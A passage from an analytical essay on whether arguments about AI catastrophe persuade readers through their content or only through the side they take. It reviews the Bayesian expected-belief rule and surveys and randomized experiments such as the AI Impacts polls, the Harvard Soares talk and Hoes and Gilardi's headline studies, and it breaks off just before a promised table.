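The check is much harder to pass if she learns the result of the coin toss before reading. The toss has no bearing on whether AI will destroy humanity, so she should stay at 10% when she learns she will read the case for catastrophe. Her average belief after reading should then also be 10%. Her belief can rise if the case is better than she expected, but only if it would have fallen had the case been worse. If she knows she will go up to 14% however strong or weak the case is, she is breaking the rule.

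### Arguments that are weaker than expected

So a bad argument for a claim can be evidence against it. *Updating on Bad Arguments* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this with an example. The writer gives a 10% chance that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent. A sensible friend thinks it was, and may well have a good argument, but the evidence he gives turns out to be irrelevant. The writer should then lower the estimate below 10%, though most people would leave it there on the grounds that anyone can argue badly for a true claim.

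The post gives no further numbers, so the ones here are hypothetical. If the estimate starts at 10%, Richard has a 40% chance of producing a good argument, and a good argument would raise the estimate to 16%, then a bad one has to lower it to 6%. This is because 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 6 = 10. If Richard is a world expert with an 80% chance of producing a good argument, and a good argument would raise the estimate to only 12%, then a bad one should lower it to 2%.

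A commenter objected that learning that Richard disagreed should have raised the estimate before he made his argument. The post's author agreed that the estimate should rise then and fall again after the bad argument, but thought it should still end below 10% for anyone who already knew that some smart people disagreed.

Direction following can be sensible, because a knowledgeable person's taking a side is some evidence for that side, even before they give any reasons. In an experiment, the side is assigned at random, so it is not evidence. But participants usually don't know this, and may react as they would to a real advocate who had studied the question.

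In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins used a game to test whether people really lower their estimates after a weak argument. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but a judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick.

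The study's 723 participants first guessed which stick from an example set a contestant would show. They then acted as judges, and some saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant who wanted the judge to say "longer". Taken at face value, a six-inch stick slightly favors that contestant. But if it is her longest, the other four are six inches or shorter, and the average is probably below five inches.

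About two thirds of the participants had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When they saw a weak stick, they moved away from the contestant's side, to 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 is neutral. Participants without that expectation stayed at 50.1. The researchers did not randomly assign these expectations, so the two groups might have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were thinking. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if people just move toward whichever side the evidence is meant to support. It also means movement away from a message is not always a failure of reasoning.

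Written arguments are harder to interpret than sticks because a reader doesn't know how good the best possible argument for AI catastrophe would be, or whether the researchers picked the best one they could find. If she assumes they picked an argument at random, she can infer much less from a poor one.

The expected-belief rule applies across all the texts a reader thought she might see. A thousand people can therefore all move up after the same text without breaking the rule, because that text may have been better than any of them expected. It would be suspicious if readers moved up after every text in favor of a claim, good or bad, even when they knew the side in advance. A researcher needs many texts to test for this.

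### When being convinced tells a reader little

All this assumes that readers can tell a good argument from a bad one. Scott Alexander couldn't when he read Velikovsky, as he describes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (first published January 2013). He gave up evaluating arguments about ancient history, and named the essay after the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure.

This can make sense even if the likelihood ratio of his being convinced isn't exactly 1. Suppose a skilled writer could convince him 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false. The ratio is then 1.06, and he should raise his probability for the claim from 10% to only 10.5%, however overwhelming the argument feels. If an expert would be convinced 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, her ratio is 3, and she should go from 10% to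 25%.

Alexander had an unusually good reason to think false claims would often convince him, because the cranks who had convinced him contradicted one another. As he points out on Slate Star Codex, Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the earth's orbit.

The expected-belief rule supports the same conclusion. If Alexander knew that any well-written book on ancient history would raise his belief from 1% to 90%, he would be almost certain of a ninetyfold rise, but the rule allows at most a 1 in 90 chance of one. He avoids the contradiction by not changing his belief. He says that if someone offers him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will nod, agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind.

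He sees the same caution in good doctors. People complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and also that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. He thinks doctors ignore new studies because so many are wrong. They wait for repeated trials and for organizations that review them. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand*, a philosophy paper, starts from the similar observation that few laypeople are competent to judge the evidence about conspiracy theories, and that those who reject such theories nearly always rely on sources they trust. A person who does this bases her view on which side her sources take, and she may be right to.

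Alexander himself later gave one of the better replies. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, published on Slate Star Codex's successor, Astral Codex Ten, he describes believing in Atlantis as a teenager. He had even learned to scuba dive and seen what looked like underwater pyramids. The skeptics he consulted called believers stupid or racist, or asked whether he thought he was smarter than every historian. None of them explained the pyramids, and it took him years to learn enough geology to see how natural processes can make rocks look artificial.

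He also argues that "trust experts" is hard to apply. When he looked up whether premenstrual dysphoric disorder exists only in certain cultures, he found a *Slate* article that said yes and a *Vox* article that said no. Each cited about five studies and blamed the opposite view on sexism. Someone who had never practiced weighing evidence would not have known which to believe. He suggests practicing on questions where experts overwhelmingly agree, because a person can compare her answer with theirs and find out where she went wrong.

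The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was only partly persuaded. Cranks email him every day about computer science, quantum mechanics and now AI, and he thinks some of them would do better to trust the experts and never think for themselves again. In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander largely agrees. He writes that, to a first approximation, people should trust experts over their own judgment, partly because many false arguments closely resemble correct ones. But he adds that anyone can exploit this trust by misreporting what experts think. He cites a *New York Times* article that reported that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers and implied that most were opposed. In fact, 19% were opposed, and the rest were unsure or hadn't answered.

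I think practice is the more useful reply, because a reader can use it to measure and improve her likelihood ratio. If she checks her judgment on settled questions, she may discover that false arguments fool her 90% of the time, or only 40%. But AI catastrophe is not a settled question, and a good record on vouchers or ivermectin may not carry over to it. She can still check some parts of an argument, such as whether a cited experiment found what the writer claims. The results of those checks may have a likelihood ratio well away from 1 even when her overall feeling of being convinced does not.

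### Tests that separate the explanations

The most direct test is to compare a real argument with a placebo, which makes the same claim without giving reasons. If the real argument raises the average estimate by six points and the placebo raises it by four, the reasons account for roughly two of the six points. The comparison is imperfect because a placebo may remind people of real reasons they have heard elsewhere, or people may take the bare claim as a sign that somebody knowledgeable believes it.

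Comparing strong arguments with weak ones is less extreme and closer to what people read in everyday life. Researchers need to measure strength independently of how far the arguments moved people, or their reasoning will be circular. They could ask specialists to rate the arguments beforehand. They should also keep the length and tone similar because, as Mutz pointed out, extra length may persuade people by itself.

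A rebuttal aimed at one premise allows a clearer test. Half the participants could read an argument that depends on AI systems gaining power through superior competence, and the other half an argument that AI will help terrorists build weapons. Everyone would then read the reply that competence is only one form of power. People who respond to the content should lower their estimates of the risk mainly if they read the first argument, and they should lose more confidence in the premise about competence than in the others. People who respond to the side a text takes should lower their estimates by about the same amount in both groups.

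Someone who already knows an argument has little to learn from reading it again, so its likelihood ratio the second time should be close to 1. A study could test this by showing the argument to a random half of the participants a week early. Comparing AI researchers with the general public would be a poor test, because the two groups differ in so many other ways. Even so, a second reading could restore an effect of the first that had faded, and a familiar argument can become more vivid. Carlsmith describes feeling more worried when he saw new AI systems do what he had fully expected, a reaction he suspects was mostly his own error.

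The order of reading shouldn't matter to a perfect reasoner, because multiplying the odds by 1.5 and then by 0.67 gives the same result as multiplying in the reverse order. It does matter to a reader who starts at 10% and moves a fifth of the way toward 100% after any text for catastrophe and a fifth of the way toward zero after any text against it. She ends at 22.4% if she reads the case for catastrophe first and at 26.4% if she reads it last. Order is still a weak test, because a direction follower who adds and subtracts a fixed number of points would end at the same probability either way, and a content tracker may show an order effect from remembering the last text better.

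None of the five tests separates direction following from demand effects very well, because a participant who wants to please the researchers also responds to the side an argument takes. Delayed surveys and payments, like those used in the political experiments, separate the two better.

| Test | Content tracking predicts | Direction following predicts | A demand effect predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
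| Placebo argument | No rise, or a small fall if the reader expected real reasons | As large a rise as after a real argument | As large a rise as after a real argument |
| Strong against weak argument, same side | A larger rise after the strong one; the weak one may cause a fall | Equal rises | Equal rises, if both make the researchers' hopes equally obvious |
| Rebuttal aimed at one premise | A fall mainly among people whose argument used that premise | An equal fall whatever argument they read | An equal fall whatever argument they read |
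| Readers who already know the argument | Little or no movement | As much movement as among new readers | As much movement as among new readers |
| Order of reading | The same final estimate in either order, if memory is good | Often a final estimate closer to the last text's side | A final answer closer to the last text's side, if people take it as the hint |

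## Before-and-after surveys with arguments about AI catastrophe

Katja Grace and Nathan Young drew up AI Impacts' list of ten arguments about AI catastrophe. They were curious whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to convince other people, so they polled the American public. The answers confused them so much that they ran the poll four times. Grace describes the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* and warns that the poll was "small and scrappy".

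AI Impacts recruited about 570 people, 500 of them for the main round, through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies. Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause people to go extinct or "be substantially disempowered". They then read a short text, either one of the ten arguments or a placebo. They said whether they understood it, what they thought of it and how compelling it was on a scale from 1 to 5, then answered the opening question again. They gave their probabilities by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%.

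The average p(doom) was 24% and the median was 11%. One commenter doubted that people meant it, since the world would look different if the typical person really believed there was a one in nine chance of extinction. Another complained that "substantially disempowered" could describe many outcomes that aren't especially bad. Both complaints are about the level of the answers. The change between a reader's two answers to the same question is a little more reliable, as long as the reader understands the question the same way both times.

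### With and without counterarguments

In the first round, each argument was followed by its counterarguments. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it had just called the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young came to suspect that the counterarguments were lowering estimates, and when they left counterarguments out of the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise after a real argument was about 1.3 percentage points.

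One way to estimate how easily chance could produce these splits is to ignore everyone whose answer stayed the same and treat each of the others as a coin toss. In the round with counterarguments, 28 people changed their answers, and 28 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 about 1.3% of the time. In the main round, 20% and 15% of 500 people are about 100 and 75, and 175 tosses give a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. (Grace rounded the percentages, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 13%.) The fall with counterarguments is therefore harder to attribute to chance than the rise without them, even though that round surveyed less than a tenth as many people.

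The difference between the two groups is also bigger than chance would normally produce. But Grace and Young did not randomly decide who would see counterarguments. They compared separate rounds, which may have differed in other ways. For example, 70% of the 40 people who saw counterarguments changed their answer, twice the share in the main round. Perhaps the longer text gave them more to react to, or perhaps more of them used the slider, where people often fail to select the same number twice. Such slips should raise and lower answers about equally often, so they wouldn't explain why 21 people moved in one direction and 7 in the other.

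If the counterarguments did cause the reversal, it looks odd, because a rebuttal that completely refutes an argument should only return a reader to where she started, and these readers ended up lower. A commenter on the post found it "embarrassing (as a human)" that the counterarguments could flip the sign so dramatically. Direction following would easily explain the drop. In the published list, AI Impacts gives up to three counterarguments for each argument and puts them last, so a reader who just counts sides or goes with whatever she read most recently will finish below her starting point.

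Content tracking can explain the drop too, because most people already have beliefs about the subject. A participant may have believed for years, perhaps from films, that a more intelligent species always ends up in charge. She learns nothing new from the list's "second species" argument, which makes the same point in four steps. But one of the counterarguments is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. If she hadn't thought of that, it weakens her earlier belief and gives her a good reason to rate the risk lower than she did before.

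The commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response. If estimates flipped again, that would suggest that readers go along with whatever they read last. The commenter hoped instead that a response would cancel the effect of merely seeing that a counterargument exists, and leave the effect of the argument itself.

The 1.3-point rise without counterarguments is small, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 for a reader who starts at 24%. The answers could plausibly have a standard deviation of 25 points, since the mean is so far above the median. The rise would then be about a twentieth of a standard deviation, or half the effect Coppock expects from a typical political message. The texts were only a few sentences long, and most participants had presumably already heard that AI might be dangerous.

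The answer format probably made a bigger difference than many of the arguments did. People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, as one would expect if some of them were trying to give the same answer and missing. People who pressed buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number. That surprised Grace, because someone has to change her mind a lot to leave a range as wide as 5–25%. People who pressed buttons also gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Grace accepts Young's explanation that having separate buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

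The button format also affects the average rise. Grace converted each button into roughly the geometric mean of its range, which is about 11% for 5–25%. Someone who moved from the 1–5% button to the 5–25% button would count as rising from about 2% to 11%, even if her actual estimate had risen from 4% to 6%.

### The argument about music

The placebo began with the same words as the other texts, "Here is an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity", but the argument that followed was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

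The music text was third worst of the eleven at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. Grace called this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can tell the difference. A commenter replied that the text is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music. Participants were asked how compelling they found "this argument", and someone who thought AI will obviously change music could reasonably give it a 4 without thinking that AI threatens anybody. Another commenter concluded that the compellingness ratings were effectively meaningless and that the changes in probability were the better measure.

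The commenters are probably right about the ratings, and the ranking is also less informative than it appears. All eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3. The 500 people were divided among the texts, so each had about 45 readers. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is typical of a five-point scale, the highest and lowest averages among eleven equally compelling texts would still differ by about half a point by chance. Each text would have a 27% chance of ranking in the top three.

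The ranking by change in probability is noisy for the same reason. At the average rates, about 9 of a text's 45 readers would move up and 7 would move down. Chance alone would often change that two-person difference by four people in either direction. The placebo ranks low, as we would expect if readers track content, but with this much noise its rank alone is very weak evidence that they do.

The ranking as a whole is more informative. Grace and Young originally asked whether the arguments they thought weakest would do worst, and those arguments roughly did. Three arguments did best at raising estimates: that AI would give some people the power to impose a future others would find catastrophic, that it would speed up the development of dangerous technologies, and that events would move too fast for humans to control. The arguments about AI agents and AI as a rival species came next. Leaving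 aside the placebo, the bottom four were the argument from expert opinion and three that Grace and Young had considered poor: that nobody understands how AI systems work inside, that AI will intensify harmful competition, and that AI will have large impacts, which tend to bring large risks.

If the order were random, three particular arguments would all fall among the lowest four of ten only about one time in 30. This is some evidence that people responded to quality, or at least to what two specialists regard as quality. The evidence would be stronger if Grace and Young had published their own ranking before the poll. People may also have responded to length, which would have produced much the same order. In the published list, the arguments about competition, large impacts and expert opinion have two steps each, while the six most successful arguments have three or four.

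### Why expert opinion did worst

The argument from expert opinion did worst, behind even the music text. The argument is roughly that the people best placed to judge the danger include AI researchers, forecasting experts and specialists in AI risk, and that the median members of these groups often take the possibility of human extinction or something similar quite seriously. Grace found the result interesting because people constantly make this argument in public.

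Two commenters noticed the number in the argument. According to one, participants in the poll read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. (The published version gives 0.4% to 5%.) More than half of the participants had started above 5%. Someone who started at 24% and gave experts' views the same weight as her own would drop to about 14%. She would become less worried because she understood an argument for taking the danger seriously.

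This would be a good example of content tracking in which readers move away from the side a message takes. Direction following can't explain it, because the text makes its side clear. A demand effect can't easily explain it either, since a participant who wanted to please Grace and Young would be unlikely to lower her estimate.

But the commenters came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and with about 45 readers per text, this argument could have come last by chance. People's numerical guesses also tend to move toward whatever number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, so some participants may have lowered their estimates after reading "5%" without considering what experts know.

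Grace published the individual answers, so part of this would be easy to check. If people moved toward the 5% figure, those who started below 5% should have gone up and those who started above it should have gone down. A new survey would be needed to tell whether they moved out of respect for experts or just drifted toward a number they had seen. It would show some people 5% as the view of AI researchers and show others the same number in an unrelated sentence. One commenter proposed naming individual experts with more extreme opinions, such as Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, and including the skeptic Yann LeCun as a check. If readers use the content, LeCun's view should lower their estimates even under a heading that introduces it as an argument for danger.

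### News articles and videos

Longer messages have produced larger rises. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, surveyed 350 Americans in seven groups of 50. Each group read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose in all seven groups, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

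The researchers thought trust in the outlet explained many of the differences. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. About half of the participants ranked AI higher among the most likely causes of human extinction, or mentioned it for the first time, after items from the more trusted outlets, compared with about 30% after the Fox items. If trust caused the difference, readers were responding to more than the side a message took, but they weren't necessarily weighing its reasons.

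The probability estimates fit that explanation less well. A Fox video raised them by about 8 points, the same as *The Economist*. The most effective item and one of the two least effective were both articles in *Time*. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, raised the average by 11 points, while one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. Both took the same side in the same magazine, so something about the articles themselves may have mattered. But each had only 50 readers, so the difference may have been luck. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, two equally persuasive articles would show a gap of seven points or more about 8% of the time.

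The study had no comparison group, and participants may have guessed what an organization concerned about extinction would like to hear.

### A book talk at Harvard

The most recent of these surveys took place in March 2026 at Harvard University, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and put counterarguments to him, and the audience had another 13 minutes. One of Kestin's questions was whether language models might be easier to align with human values than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing.

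*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey given to the audience before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times.

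They were already worried before the event, when their average estimate was 50.5%. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question, without the assumption about companies, and averaged 16.2%, with a median of 5%. After the event, the audience's average was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people had moved to a higher range, 6 had moved to a lower one and 54 had stayed in the same range. If moves up and down had been equally likely, a split that uneven would come up about once in 8,500 tries.

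Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that 29 in 35 people who change their estimates raise them, over the hypothesis that half do. They chose the figure of 29 in 35 because it fits the data best. The ratio is strong evidence that estimates rose, but it doesn't show why.

The differences between attendees are more useful. Kestin and Soares asked how much people had heard about the subject before that day:

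| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all, and moved up.

The people who already knew the arguments best changed their estimates least, as we would expect if people respond to the content of an argument. The groups started from similar estimates, so the experts' smaller change wasn't just a result of starting near the top of the scale.

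Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have gone down because they could better appreciate points such as the one about language models. That is possible, but only two people went down, which could be chance, since two tosses of a fair coin both come up tails a quarter of the time. The decline from newcomers to people who knew "a great deal" is based on more people, so it deserves more weight.

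The same pattern could have other causes. People who have read a lot about a subject usually have firmer opinions, and may resist a speaker for that reason, whether or not the arguments are new to them. Newcomers may also be more inclined to adopt what seems to be the view of the people around them. And Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people whose estimates had just jumped might have decided that they had known only a little beforehand, while those whose estimates hadn't changed might have concluded that they had heard it all before.

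Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who worked on AI or studied it at graduate level, most of them academics. They rated nine statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, before and after reading a randomly chosen passage. Three passages were warnings about technology, and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk served as a baseline. Field found only a slight trend toward greater concern, not clearly distinguishable from chance.

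Yet many of these experts did not know the arguments well. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were enough to make people change their minds, Field's experts should have changed theirs more than they did. Firm professional opinions may have kept them from doing so. But a short passage is much less than an hour with Soares, each passage had fewer than 30 readers, and only a tenth of the people Field contacted took part.

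The Harvard survey also had no comparison group, such as people who attended an hour-long event in the same hall on another subject, so some of the six-point rise may have come just from thinking about extinction in a crowd. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced social pressure, but Kestin and Soares accept that some attendees may still have felt they ought to report a higher number.

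Self-selection also limits the result. It can't explain why attendees moved during the event, but people who spend an evening on a book with that title may be unusually ready to agree with its author. The 40 people who answered only beforehand may include some who left unimpressed. To cancel the majority that moved up, however, at least 23 of them would have had to move down and none up, which is hard to believe.

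Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the paper. This matters little for the raw counts, which are simple, but more for their interpretation. For example, people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that they genuinely updated their beliefs. But someone who sided with a speaker because he was impressive would probably feel more confident too.

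An older experiment had the comparison group that the Harvard survey lacked. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), Scott Alexander reports asking more than 3,000 of his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander called it a placebo, though it was more of an ordinary comparison text because it wasn't presented as an essay about AI risk. Overall concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and readers of all four AI essays ended up more concerned than Carroll's readers. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later, although roughly a third of the participants did not return for the follow-up.

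Readers who knew only a little about AI risk became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 points for readers overall. The difference is in the same direction as at Harvard, but Alexander did not consider it clear, even with about 1,000 such readers.

Alexander also asked about individual steps in the argument, such as whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile and whether it would then defeat humanity. The essays concentrated on different steps, so under content tracking each would mainly raise belief in the steps it defended. Alexander found little sign of this, which slightly surprised him. He suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised nearly all their answers, which sounds much like direction following, but he thought the data were too noisy to be sure.

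One of Alexander's commenters thought some people were just being polite, and wondered whether the study would replicate "if someone less beloved than you" ran it. Alexander replied that some readers of the Carroll essay had asked what it had to do with AI risk, so at least those readers had not recognized it as the comparison text.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson found a much larger effect in *Effective AI Outreach*. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and he paid the other 80 through Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants. On average, they spent three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said that the reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 2% said less concerned. Wilson concluded that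 changing people's views on the subject is "highly tractable".

He never asked how concerned they were beforehand. He asked only whether the reading had changed their concern, and people are bad at answering that. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, give the example of Roy Moore, a Republican who ran for the Senate in Alabama in 2017. After several women accused him of sexual misconduct, a pollster asked voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Most of those voters presumably meant that they supported Moore anyway.

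In a series of experiments, Graham and Coppock compared people's answers to such questions with the effects they measured by random assignment, and found that the answers overstated how much people had changed. The overstatement shrank when people could first give their opinion on the issue, which suggests that many had been using the question about change to express that opinion. In Wilson's pilot, someone who had worried about AI for years might well have chosen "much more concerned" for the same reason.

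His answer options made the problem worse. One was for being less concerned, one was for no change and three were for being more concerned, so a person clicking at random had a 60% chance of reporting greater concern. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3, which means random clicking would have produced an average of 1.0. The actual average was 1.5. Some of his participants probably did become more worried, but the 79% figure is very weak evidence of how many.

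This problem affects comparisons between the four texts less, because everybody had the same options. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI scored 1.88, a text on experts' views 1.52, an analogy about superintelligence 1.36 and an explanation of how AI might take its goals too literally 1.24. Differences of that size would arise fairly often by chance with 25 readers per text. People also spent the longest on the most effective text, at just over four minutes.

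The text on experts' views did comparatively well here, even though a similar argument had come last in the AI Impacts polls. Wilson asked about concern rather than probability. His readers hadn't just written down their own probability estimate, so an expert's lower one would have had less effect on their answers.

### The Munk Debate

Surveys like these mostly present one side, or one side with some objections. On June 22, 2023, a paying audience in Toronto heard both sides at equal length in a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds.

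Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and it isn't clear how many people replied. One viewer put final support for the motion at 61%, which would mean a six-point swing.

The official figure also doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because it is a net swing. A summary from Munk Debates (2023) states that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a net swing of three points would also result if 20% had switched one way and 17% the other.

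The swing also doesn't show that LeCun and Mitchell had better arguments, or even more persuasive ones. If both teams were equally persuasive and each won over 10% of the people who had arrived on the other side, Bengio and Tegmark would lose 6.7% of the audience and gain 3.3%, because they started with twice as many supporters. Support for the motion would fall from 67% to 63.6%, a slightly larger drop than the official swing.

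## Randomized experiments with messages about AI's risks and benefits

Nobody knows how the Munk Debate audience would have voted if they had heard a debate on another subject instead. Several research teams have addressed this problem by randomly assigning people to read different messages. Their largest experiments have far more participants than the before-and-after surveys, but the messages are more like news items than arguments, and many aren't about catastrophe.

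### Headlines about extinction

Some people who worry about AI complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. The largest set of experiments tested this complaint. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 10,800 people in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

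Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The comparison group read none. They started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers.

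Participants then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. In February, people who had read the existential headlines rated AI's capability of causing existential harm 0.28 points higher than the comparison group did, on a scale from 1 to 5. In June, the difference was 0.25 points. Hoes and Gilardi also used a scale from 1 to 10 in June, and the difference on that scale was 0.31 points. This is about 3% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top, compared with 6% for the June result on the shorter scale.

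The ten-point result is also less certain. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would look statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, both five-point results were still clear, but the ten-point result could easily have been chance.

None of these figures can be converted into p(doom), because a reader may become more confident that AI could destroy humanity without thinking that it will. After their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi saw that people's answers might also mix how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so they added separate questions about each. The likelihood question, which asked about the next ten years, comes closest to p(doom), but the article's estimates of the headlines' effect on those answers cover only immediate harms.

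Participants thought existential harm was less likely than immediate harm, but they rated the impact of the two, if they happened, about the same. They probably gave a high rating to anything that sounded serious, rather than believing that a threat to humanity's survival matters no more than job losses or misinformation. If so, we can learn little about people's detailed beliefs from small differences on these scales.

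A headline and a few lines of text also have little room for reasons. The headlines may have worked without readers weighing an argument, either because readers learned that serious people were worried or because they trusted what looked like a quality newspaper. Since the comparison group read nothing, part of the effect may have come from spending a few minutes on grim news about AI. The people who read about immediate harms would be a stricter comparison group, because they also read five worrying items.

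### Good news and bad news

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages on both sides of a narrower question, whether AI is good or bad for the environment. Each of 2,142 Americans read one of four paragraphs or none. The favorable text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The unfavorable text said that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. Each text had two versions, one crediting a scientific source and the other a news article.

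Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). People who read neither text averaged 8.5. The favorable text raised the average by 20.5 points, and the unfavorable text lowered it by 29.4. If answers had a standard deviation of about 50 points, which is plausible on a scale this wide, these effects would be 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations, several times the effect Coppock expects from a typical political message.

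One likely reason is that few people had a settled opinion on the subject. Those who had read any of the paragraphs rated their own knowledge of AI and the environment about 4 to 5 points lower, out of 100, than those who had read nothing. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people had not previously tried to reconcile AI's energy use with its potential to save energy. After reading a few figures, they may have realized how little they knew.

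Brodeur and colleagues also asked readers what the text claimed about AI's impact, again from −100 to 100. The average answer was above 70 for the favorable text and below −70 for the unfavorable one. Starting from the comparison group's average, readers therefore moved at most 33% of the way toward the favorable text's position and at most 37% of the way toward the unfavorable one's. This pattern could come from readers who always move a third of the way toward whatever they read, without considering any of its figures, or from careful readers who realize that one short paragraph leaves out most of the subject.

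The cited source made almost no difference. The favorable text raised ratings by 20.4 points when it cited a scientific study and by 20.7 when it cited a news article. The unfavorable text lowered ratings by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. If readers had mainly been deferring to authority, the scientific versions should have had larger effects. But both versions contained the same numbers, and readers may have assumed that the journalist got them from a scientist.

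Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, also varied both the content and the source of their messages. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, and the experiment measured support for regulation, so it is less relevant to beliefs about catastrophe.

Much shorter messages seem to have much smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in which one group read a sentence saying that, according to some, AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Another group read that, according to some, AI brings many dangers and could end humanity (the "Pandora's box" frame). Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the gloomy one and 58% among people who read neither.

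These sentences are nearly placebo arguments, because they report that some people hold a view and give no reason for it. The gap between the two opposing messages was four percentage points, less than the five points Coppock expects from one typical message compared with none. This suggests that naming a side has some effect, and that a fuller message adds to it. But the comparison is rough, since the messages in the experiments differed in topic as well as length.

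Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures alone had no effect on opinion, but they changed the effect of the sentences. A killer robot from a film makes it fairly obvious which side a message is on, so people who simply followed such signals should have become less favorable to AI.

### Did readers just turn for or against AI?

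Some readers may see only two sides, one for AI and one against it. Any bad news about AI would make such a reader think worse of it in every respect, so reading about extinction would raise her estimate of job losses. Hoes and Gilardi asked all participants about immediate harms as well, so their experiments can be used to look for this pattern. The table shows how much the existential headlines raised each rating of AI's capability to cause harm.

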